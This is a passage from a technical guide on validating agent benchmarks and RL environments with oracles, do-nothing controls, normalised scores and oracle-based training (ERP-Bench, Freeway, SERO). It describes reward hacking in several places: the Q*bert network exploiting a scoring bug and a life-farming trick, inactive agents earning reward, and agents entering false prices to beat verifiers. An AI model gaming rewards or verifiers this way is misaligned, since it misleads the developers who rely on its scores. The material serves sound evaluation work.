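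Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, gives the example of a task where the agent must process invoices that contain spelling mistakes. The task author's solution uses a particular similarity measure to match each misspelt name to the closest correct one. It works because the author made up the mistakes and knows that this measure can handle them. The same solution would have failed on other, equally plausible mistakes.

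A good oracle for a fault-diagnosis task should run the commands that reveal the fault before it applies the repair. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) treats a solution that goes straight to the answer as a warning sign, as when the solution to an encryption task already contains the key. Exploratory commands make hidden assumptions easier to notice but don't remove all of them. For example, the sales script could inspect the file and still save its answer under a name that no command in the container would reveal.

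Bercovich also suggests a test for whether an instruction is sufficient. If two experts each wrote a verifier from the instruction alone, any solution that passed one should pass the other. In the sales task, the experts would probably choose different names for the total, and the disagreement would reveal the gap in the instruction before any agent ran.

If agents are already failing, the task author can temporarily add the disputed detail to the instruction. If that one sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, most of the difficulty came from a missing fact. If a well-guided agent still fails, Bercovich advises examining the verifier more closely.

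Developers disagree about whether to change the instructions or the tests when the two don't match. The company Z.ai published a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which it edited instructions to state what the tests check. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues argue that stating the test's expectations gives away part of the answer. Bercovich considers it simpler to tighten the instructions, because verifiers are harder to get right.

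Whether to change the instruction or the test depends on what the instruction leaves out. Naming `total_usd` in the instruction doesn't reveal the answer, and a test that searched the report for any matching number might accept a file full of guesses. But if the test requires a particular algorithm that the task doesn't need, the test should change, because stating the requirement would only make an arbitrary rule explicit.

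### Anchor and ERP-Bench

When people write the four parts of a task separately, the parts can describe slightly different tasks. Rana and Ivanov (2026) call this artifact drift in *Anchor* and try to prevent it by generating all four parts from one source. They used their method to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, software that companies use to manage sales, purchases, stock and manufacturing.

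The source is a constraint program: a list of unknown quantities, the rules they must satisfy and usually a cost to minimise. Anchor works as follows:

1. An expert describes a type of work, such as buying stock to fill customers' orders, and an engineer writes it as a constraint program.
2. A generator fills in the numbers, such as prices, deadlines and stock levels.
3. A solver looks for the best plan and proves that no better one exists under the rules. If it can't, Anchor rejects the numbers and draws new ones.
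4. Four translation programs turn the solved problem into an instruction, a starting database, an oracle script and a verifier.

In one of the easy tasks, four customers order 4, 7, 12 and 9 office panels, due in 6 to 8 days. The company has 27 panels in stock and needs 32. It sells each panel for $442.85 and must keep a margin of at least 28.7% on any new panels it buys. Four suppliers offer them:

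| Offer | Price per panel | Delivery | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | $380.63 | 3 days | 3–31 | Margin of only 14% |
| Priority | $278.72 | 6 days | 11–31 | Margin of 37%, on time |
| Scheduled freight | $253.30 | 12 days | 9–16 | Too late |
| Bulk | $143.53 | 18 days | 18–31 | Too late |

The solver's plan buys 11 panels from the priority supplier for the two smaller orders and fills the others from stock. The oracle script enters these orders in Odoo, and the verifier checks the final database. Buying only the five missing panels by express would be a good near miss. The panels would arrive on time and the total cost would be $1,903 instead of $3,066, but the purchase would break the margin rule.

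#### The results of the checks

The oracle earned full reward on all 300 tasks, and the do-nothing agent earned zero on all of them. Without a safeguard, two types of task would have rewarded inactivity, as τ-bench's refusal tasks did. In 28 tasks, a supplier or production line has failed, and the score favours plans that stay close to the original, which an untouched plan does perfectly. In others, the agent has to sort acceptable orders from unacceptable ones, and an agent that does nothing still handles the unacceptable orders correctly by leaving them unconfirmed. Rana and Ivanov therefore set the whole reward to zero if the agent leaves the relevant records or the broken plan untouched.

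Rana and Ivanov also looked for any attempt that satisfied every rule and beat the solver's best plan. Such an attempt would mean that the constraint program or the verifier was wrong. An agent could, for instance, enter a falsely low price in a purchase order. The verifier guards against this by calculating the cost from the suppliers' offers and separately checking the price the agent entered.

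None of the 16,159 attempts by language-model agents beat the certified optimum. However, an attempt had to satisfy all the rules to beat it, and only about 3,900 did. In 24 of the 300 tasks, including the panel task, there is no cost to minimise, so no attempt could beat the optimum. The result is good evidence that the cost calculation has no easy exploit, although nobody had told the agents to look for one.

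This check can't detect a rule that is missing from the constraint program. If the program for a task that minimises spending omitted a margin rule, the solver could choose a cheap plan that broke the rule. An agent that chose the same plan would match the certified score but not exceed it.

#### The rejected samples

While generating the 300 tasks, Anchor rejected 732 sets of numbers, 275 in quick preliminary tests and 457 at the solver stage. Rana and Ivanov describe the 457 as solver timeouts, rejected after a 15-second retry. A timeout doesn't prove that a problem has no solution, so if that description is right, some of these sets may have been solvable.

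The timings suggest that few of the 457 rejections were really timeouts. The solver ran for 652 seconds in total, including failed calls and retries, so at most 43 retries could have used the full 15 seconds. An appendix to the paper also lists 408 solver results as "infeasible", meaning the solver proved that no solution exists, and 59 as "unknown". These are counts of results, not samples, so they don't add up to 457, but most of the rejections were probably sound.

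Discarding a solvable sample costs the set only some variety, since each task that remains has a working solution.

### One source or several

Deriving the instruction, the oracle and the verifier from a common source prevents many mistakes. If the margin rule changes from 28.7% to 30%, all three change with it. When different people maintain them separately, one person can easily miss the update.

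The drawback is that an error in the shared specification passes every agreement check. Suppose the suppliers in the panel task quote delivery in working days, but the expert forgets to mention this, so the program counts calendar days. The order scheduled for day 6 would arrive on day 8, after the customer's deadline. The oracle would still earn full reward and the do-nothing agent zero, and no attempt would beat the optimum. A language model comparing the four parts would also find that they agree.

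Rana and Ivanov accept this objection. They write that a common source doesn't guarantee a correct specification, and that someone still has to validate it independently. Ten people with experience of such software gave about 20 hours of interviews and spent another 20 hours reviewing early tasks. A language-model reviewer also compared the tasks with Odoo's own code and documentation, which are outside the specification. When a reviewer finds a mistake, the engineer corrects it once and regenerates every task it affected.

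This answer is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a small amount of review. The 300 tasks come from 29 patterns, so 20 hours allows about 40 minutes per pattern, which is much more thorough than four minutes per task. However, a mistake that reviewers miss will usually affect about ten tasks, and one in a shared rule, such as delivery times, could affect nearly all 300.

When parts of a task are written separately, a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake, as in the earlier stock example. *Veritas* (2026) has a language model write the verifier from the task's description and tools, without access to any reference solution. The model must also check whether each test would accept a correct answer written differently.

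*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in engineering software, tests its verifiers on several kinds of submission. The task authors label alternative and defective submissions before running the verifier, and a second person reviews the labels without seeing the verifier's output. After repairs, the verifiers accepted all 96 reference solutions in the sample and all 85 alternative solutions, and rejected all 21 empty submissions. They also rejected reports that claimed results without supplying the files.

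A developer can combine the two approaches by generating the tasks from one specification, then asking someone who hasn't seen it to solve one task from each pattern and write a few near misses. For ERP-Bench, that would mean 29 independent solutions instead of 300. A disagreement on any of them would point to a mistake in the specification, its translation or the new solution.

### When to run the gates again

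A task that passes the check can later fail it, even if nobody has edited the task. The table lists changes that should prompt another run of the check.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Image or dependency | A new package version breaks the solution or the tests | The oracle and do-nothing agent on every affected task |
| Hardware or container service | Memory limits, file access or network rules differ | The oracle several times, with peak time and memory in the log |
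| Verifier | A repair that blocks a shortcut also rejects correct work | The oracle, alternative solutions and every control policy |
| Instruction | The new wording no longer matches the tests | The gates, plus an attempt by someone who hasn't seen the tests |
| No edit | A website or package server changes | The oracle on a regular schedule |

Even a more powerful machine can cause a failure. In the Terminal-Bench task `caffe-cifar-10`, the software build started more parallel jobs when it detected more processors, and the jobs together ran out of memory. Z.ai fixed this by limiting how many processors the build could detect.

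Bercovich recommends running the normal solution again after any repair to a verifier or container, because the repair may have made the task impossible. Rerunning the controls is just as important when a repair makes the tests more lenient. If a repair lets the sales verifier accept any name for the total, an empty report or one with the wrong number should still score 0.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what to do with agents' old results. If the first number changes, the agents must run again, for example because a task's instruction or memory limit changed. If the second changes, only the verifier is different, so maintainers can regrade the old attempts. If only the third changes, the old scores are still valid.

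The gates should run after all three kinds of change. The third covers repairing unreliable oracles and pinning dependencies, which keeps each package at one version. Either change could break a reference solution without affecting the agents' old scores.

Scheduled runs are particularly useful for catching outside changes, which reviewers find hard to spot by reading. When Buchanan and colleagues used inexpensive language models to look for tasks affected by such changes, the models' judgments agreed poorly (κ between 0.21 and 0.41). The researchers therefore rely on the oracle to find these faults, and they report that every such fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0 broke the reference solution.

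If a package server removes a library that many agents install but the reference solution never uses, the oracle will still pass while agents' scores fall. Maintainers should therefore also track each task's pass rate for a fixed agent and inspect any task where it drops suddenly.

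## Using the oracle's score as a ceiling for trained agents

After training, the developer can compare the agent's score with the oracle's. This comparison can mislead if the agent is able to beat the oracle, or if it can't match the oracle because the oracle has information the agent lacks.

### Gaps and normalised scores

If an agent averages 0.62 and the best achievable return is 1.0, its optimality gap is 0.38. That is a large gap on a task that pays at most 1 and a negligible one on a task that pays 1,000. To compare tasks with different rewards, developers use a normalised score, which measures how far the agent has moved from a random policy towards the oracle:

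normalised score = (agent − random) / (oracle − random).

Suppose the random policy averages 0.05, the agent 0.62 and the oracle 1.0. The agent's normalised score is 0.57 / 0.95, or 60%.

Now suppose the oracle reads hidden state, and no policy without that information can average more than 0.8. With 0.8 as the ceiling, the same agent scores 0.57 / 0.75, or 76%. A developer who sees 60% may overestimate how much the agent can still improve and pay for another long training run. Reports should therefore include the raw averages, so that readers can recalculate the percentage if someone finds a more accurate ceiling.

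The normalised score is unreliable when the random policy does almost as well as the oracle. If the random policy averages 0.90 and the oracle averages 1.0, an error of 0.02 in the agent's average changes its normalised score by 20 percentage points.

### The Freeway oracle

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic as often as it can in about two and a quarter minutes, and each crossing earns a point. In *An Oracle and Observations for the OpenAI Gym / ALE Freeway Environment*, Plank, Schuman and Patton (2021) describe an oracle they wrote to show researchers how well an agent could do.

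The seed determines where every car will be at every moment, so the oracle can plan around traffic that hasn't appeared yet. It finds the quickest crossing with A\*, a shortest-path search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid exploring unpromising routes. It then returns to the bottom of the screen and plans the next crossing. Each game took five or six days to compute, and all 25 ended with 34 points.

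A policy that always moves up, whatever the traffic, averages about 21.5 points over 1,000 seeds. This makes it a more demanding baseline than a policy that never moves and scores 0. The choice of baseline can change the verdict on an agent:

| Agent | Points | Normalised from never moving | Normalised from always moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent using the game's memory in an early Atari study | 19.1 | 56% | −19% |
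| Network with five neurons | Just over 32 | 94% | 84% |
| Oracle | 34 | 100% | 100% |

The early agent seems to be more than halfway to the oracle until the comparison includes a policy that ignores the cars.

The same formula works when lower numbers are better. Plank and colleagues also planned 10,000 single crossings from different starting times. Their oracle took 66.7 actions on average, compared with 113.5 for always moving up. An agent that averaged 80 actions would score (80 − 113.5) / (66.7 − 113.5), or 72%.

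The oracle's 34 points may not be the maximum. How far the chicken moves depends on the seed and on every earlier action, so two routes that reach the same height at the same time can progress differently afterwards. The search keeps only the first route it finds to each combination of height and time, so it may discard one that would have been slightly faster later. Plank and colleagues acknowledge this and expect any improvement to be minimal.

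The chicken has to climb 169 units at no more than 4 per action, so each crossing takes at least 43 actions, and a game of 2,799 actions has time for at most 65 crossings. This upper bound is loose, and the true maximum is probably much closer to 34, but an agent that scored 35 wouldn't necessarily have found a bug.

### When the ceiling is too low

A normalised score above 100% on a valid run shows that the ceiling is too low. This happened in LLM-BabyBench, where language models plan routes through a grid. Malek and colleagues measure a route's efficiency by dividing the number of actions in the route from their solver, OmniBot, by the number in the model's route. In rare instances, a model found a shorter route than OmniBot, so its efficiency was above 1.

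The averages don't show this. The highest average for single attempts was 0.955, so the developer has to compare the routes one instance at a time. Capping each result at 1 would also remove the evidence that the solver can be beaten.

A better ceiling for these grids would take little compute. The largest has 32 × 32 cells and the agent can face four directions, so a breadth-first search over walking routes covers at most 4,096 states. The search could still miss a shorter solution in which the agent picks up an object blocking its way, which the rules allow.

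Another weakness of efficiency as a measure of the agent is that Malek and colleagues calculate it only for successful attempts. Between the smallest and largest grids, Claude Opus 4.6's efficiency fell only from 0.96 to 0.93, while its success rate fell from 99.6% to 60.8%. If failures count as zero, its average efficiency falls from about 0.96 to 0.57.

An answer that continues past the goal can also distort the ratio. Qwen2.5-72B once wrote a list of 4,092 actions that happened to reach the goal partway through. Malek and colleagues divided OmniBot's three to eleven actions by the length of the whole list, which gave efficiencies of 0.003 and 0.001 on two sets of grids. Counting only the actions up to the goal would have measured the route's efficiency.

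### What to do when an agent beats the oracle

An agent that beats the oracle has either found a better policy or exploited a fault. The developer can find out which as follows:

1. Check that the agent and the oracle had the same instances, time limit, permissions and reward. In a random environment, also check that the difference is too large to be luck.
2. Replay the agent's saved actions from the same starting state and seed. If the score changes, look for an inconsistent reward before anything else.
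3. Compare the two reward traces and find the first reward that the agent received and the oracle didn't.
4. Restore the state just before that reward, watch what happens, and vary the actions to find out what triggers it.
5. Compare the behaviour with the instruction and the environment's intended rules, then choose one of the responses in the table.

| What the replay shows | Verdict | Response |
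|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task by a quicker or more reliable route | Better policy | Save the run as the new reference and recalculate earlier normalised scores |
| The rules work as intended, but the agent earns reward without doing the task | Shortcut | Change the reward and keep the run as a control policy |
| The environment breaks its own rules | Bug | Repair it, rerun the oracle and controls, and discard the affected scores |

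Step 4 requires an environment that can save its state. The Atari emulator can do this. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a saved state includes the contents of the console's memory, registers and address counters. If the environment also adds random events, the developer needs to save the random number generator's state too.

#### The Q\*bert exploit

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained neural networks to play Q\*bert, a game about jumping between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many random changes to a network, tests each version and averages the changes that scored best.

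One network completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but instead the platforms started to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching almost 1 million before the episode's time limit. The researchers could not explain why, but they called it a bug in the game.

The network triggered the bug in only eight of its 30 test runs. Its scores averaged 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the next-best network from the same method averaged 16,673. The median would have been one of the low scores, so a developer who checked only medians could have missed the bug. Each run began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, so a replay that didn't restore the exact start could easily have failed to trigger it.

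The game kept awarding points when it should have started a new level, so a developer can reject the score without knowing why that happened. Fixing the game would require finding the cause.

Another Q\*bert strategy in the same study is harder to classify. The agent waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could keep repeating the trick. Nothing in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' account suggests that this was a bug. It may be a better policy than trying to finish levels if the task is to score as many points as possible, but if the agent is supposed to finish levels, it's a shortcut and the reward needs to change.

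### When the ceiling is too high

An oracle that reads hidden state can set a ceiling that no agent could reach. Its lead over the agent then includes an information penalty as well as the learning gap. In the example at the start of this section, the best score without hidden information is 0.8, so the lead of 0.38 is a penalty of 0.20 plus a learning gap of 0.18. To reduce the penalty, the developer would have to change the task, for instance by adding the missing fact to the observation.

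A one-step example shows where the penalty comes from. A cart starts at an unknown position, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent reads a sensor whose error also has variance 1, then moves the cart once. Its reward is minus the square of the cart's final distance from 0.

- An oracle that knows the position moves the cart exactly to 0, at a cost of 0.
- The best policy without that knowledge treats half the sensor reading as its estimate of the position. Its average cost is 0.5.
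- An agent that trusts the sensor completely has an average cost of 1.

The agent's excess cost of 1 is therefore half information penalty and half learning gap. When a task has many steps, linear motion and Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter can combine all the earlier readings into a state estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Ouerdane and colleagues use this kind of system to calculate the information penalty analytically. More generally, they recommend an oracle that acts optimally given only the agent's own history, so that the agent could in principle match it.

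In most environments that calculation is too hard, but a second oracle that uses only the agent's observations can narrow the range. Suppose the developer in the example above doesn't know that the true limit is 0.8, but has such an oracle and it averages 0.75. The limit must then be between 0.75 and 1.0, so the agent's learning gap is between 0.13 and 0.38, and its normalised score is between 60% and 81%.

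Trained agents can narrow the range too. The Freeway oracle knows all the future traffic, but Plank and colleagues cite learned agents that score up to 34, the same as the oracle. Knowing the traffic in advance therefore seems to raise the score very little in that game.

Another test is to train a second agent that can see the hidden facts. If it averages 0.80 and the first agent averaged 0.62, the first agent probably scored lower because it lacked that information. If the second agent also averages 0.62, the developer should look at the training method first.

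### How discounting changes the target

Many algorithms train on discounted returns, while developers usually report undiscounted ones. The two need different ceilings. In the key-and-door grid, the oracle collects its rewards at actions 4, 8 and 12. With γ = 0.99, its return is

0.1 × 0.99³ + 0.2 × 0.99⁷ + 0.7 × 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.91.

If the training software logs discounted returns, a perfect agent levels off at 0.91. A developer who compares that with the undiscounted ceiling of 1.0 will wrongly conclude that the agent falls 0.09 short. Comparing an undiscounted return with the discounted ceiling of 0.91 makes a perfect agent appear to beat the oracle.

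A discounted score also depends on speed. An agent that waits for 18 actions and then follows the oracle's route finishes just within the limit of 30. Its undiscounted return is still 1.0, but its discounted return is about 0.76.

Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose the grid has a limit of 60 actions and a second exit, which gives a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.7 but takes 40 more actions to reach. Either exit ends the episode. Without discounting, the best policy goes to the distant exit and returns 1.3. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 40 actions reduces the reward of 1.0 to the equivalent of 0.67, so the nearer exit is better. An agent that learns the best discounted policy has an undiscounted return of 1.0, or 77% of the maximum, and more training will not increase it. Raising γ above about 0.991 makes the distant exit better.

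The developer can detect this by computing one policy that maximises the discounted return and another that maximises the undiscounted return, then comparing their undiscounted scores. If the scores differ, the discount accounts for part of the agent's gap.

### Solvable tasks that an agent can't learn

An oracle can show that a task is solvable, but an agent may still be unable to learn it. Whether it can depends on the algorithm, the starting policy and the training budget. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms can reinforce success only after the agent has reached some by chance.

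This is easy to quantify for methods such as GRPO, which learn nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of n attempts contains at least one of each with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the agent's chance of success on one attempt. For groups of eight:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with both a success and a failure |
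|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the agent needs about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one useful comparison. Its learning curve may be as flat as on an impossible task. An oracle run distinguishes the two cases by showing that a solution exists.

The oracle can also make such a task easier to learn. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of passing each of the grid's three stages: finding the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. Its overall success rate is then 0.1%. If the developer replays the oracle's first eight actions and then hands control to the agent, only the last stage remains. The success rate rises to 10%, and 57% of groups become useful. Once the agent has learned that stage, the developer can hand over earlier. Partial rewards can also help, because an agent that finds the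 key then earns more than one that doesn't.

#### Learnability in Meta-World

Meta-World's scripted policies for simulated robot tasks don't use the reward to choose their actions, so the same script can solve a task under either the original or the revised reward. Learning agents do depend on the reward. McLean and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 90% for PPO on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, but only with the revised rewards.

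That figure measures how well the tasks and rewards suit PPO in particular. The designers could add conditions to a task's reward until PPO performed as well as they wanted, so the high success rate is partly a result of tuning. Success is also lower when one network is trained on all 50 tasks at once. McLean and colleagues tested three methods for doing this with the revised rewards, and the best averaged 65.8% success.

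A developer should therefore report whether the oracle solves the task, whether a named algorithm learns it, and how much training that takes. If the oracle succeeds but the algorithm doesn't, the next step is to change the reward, the starting states or the algorithm.

### Training on the oracle's continuations

A more direct remedy is to let the agent learn from the oracle's actions. Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *SERO* for cases where the agent's own attempts contain too few successes. They argue that if every attempt in a group misses a useful sequence of actions, the agent can't learn it from better scoring of those attempts.

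SERO adds an extra step to an existing reinforcement-learning method:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task.
2. If at least one fails, SERO picks a failed attempt and a random point in it, then restores the environment to that point.
3. The oracle takes over and continues until it finishes or the remaining time runs out. It acts through the environment, so every later action follows from what actually happened.
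4. If the oracle succeeds, training makes its actions more likely. If it fails too, the agent learns nothing from that continuation.

Starting from the agent's own failures means that the examples begin in situations the agent really gets into. But the later steps may be in places that the agent would never reach by itself, so SERO gives them less weight. It scores each oracle action by how likely the agent was to choose it, using an average probability over the words and word fragments in the command. If zⱼ is that score for action j, the weight on action k is

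w₀ = 1, and wₖ = z₀ × z₁ × … × zₖ₋₁ for later actions.

Suppose the first three scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The weights on the first four actions are then 1, 0.9, 0.18 and 0.16. The second action's low score reduces the weights on the actions after it, but its own weight is still 0.9. As the agent learns to take the second action, the weights on the later actions rise.

Rong and colleagues checked whether these weights track what the agent can do. The agent reproduced all the oracle's earlier actions in 41% of trials when the weight was at least 0.5, and in none when it was below 0.05. Partway through training, 85% of the steps they examined had weights below 0.05, so most of the learning came from the early part of each continuation.

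#### The gains, and how much came from the oracle

Rong and colleagues tested SERO with two base methods, GraphGPO and HGPO, and two small language models. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a specified product. The table gives success rates without and with SERO.

| Base method and model size | ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop |
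|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.6% → 95.8% | 88.0% → 91.7% | 77.9% → 79.3% |
| HGPO, 1.5 billion | 92.2% → 94.5% | 87.2% → 90.1% | 73.7% → 77.5% |
| GraphGPO, 7 billion | 91.7% → 95.6% | 76.3% → 87.5% | 80.5% → 83.7% |
| HGPO, 7 billion | 94.0% → 94.5% | 90.9% → 91.4% | 74.5% → 79.6% |

Every success rate went up, but the half-point gains are well within the variation between test runs.

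SERO also has the model interact more with the environment during training, which could explain some of the improvement. To test this, Rong and colleagues trained the smaller GraphGPO model for 15 extra steps without an oracle, roughly matching the added interaction. Its success rates rose to 93.5% on familiar tasks and 90.4% on unfamiliar ones. More than half of SERO's gain for that model could have come from extra practice, with the oracle adding about 2.3 percentage points on familiar tasks and 1.3 on unfamiliar ones.

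Most of the oracle's value came from its later actions. When the smaller GraphGPO model learned only the first action of each continuation, its ALFWorld success rates were 87.8% and 83.9%, lower than with ordinary training. When it learned the whole continuation with equal weight on every step, the rates were 94.8% and 88.3%. Using decreasing weights instead added 1.0 and 3.4 percentage points.

These experiments don't test the hardest case, where the agent almost never succeeds. Before training, the smaller model already completed about 4% of ALFWorld tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 0.8% at a success rate of 0.1%. SERO might help more on harder tasks, since the base method would have less to learn from, but Rong and colleagues' results don't establish that. The method also requires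 an environment that can return to an earlier state and an oracle that can take over from wherever the agent went wrong, which a fixed list of actions can't do.

#### What the agent may copy

Training on an oracle's actions is riskier than using its score, because the agent can copy the oracle's faults. If the oracle and the verifier both use "10 or fewer" in the stock example, the oracle's continuations pass the verifier and the agent learns the wrong rule directly from them.

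An oracle that uses privileged information can set a valid ceiling and still be a poor policy to imitate. Suppose the key in the grid is in one of two alcoves, and a note near the start identifies the right one. Reading the note takes four extra actions, so an agent that reads it can finish in 16 and always earn 1.0. An oracle that reads the key's position from the environment's memory also earns 1.0, so its score is a ceiling the agent can reach. But the oracle never reads the note, so an agent that only imitates it won't learn to read the note either. That agent will have to guess between the alcoves, and a wrong guess leaves too little time to reach the goal. In SERO the agent also learns from its own attempts, so it could still discover the note, but imitating the oracle's actions would make that less likely.

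The WebShop oracle has this kind of privileged information because it reads the target product's identifier from the task's data, though it still searches for the product and clicks through the same pages as the agent. Before training on an oracle's actions, the developer should check that the agent could work out each action from what it has seen. An oracle that uses only the agent's observations is safer to train on, even if its score is lower.
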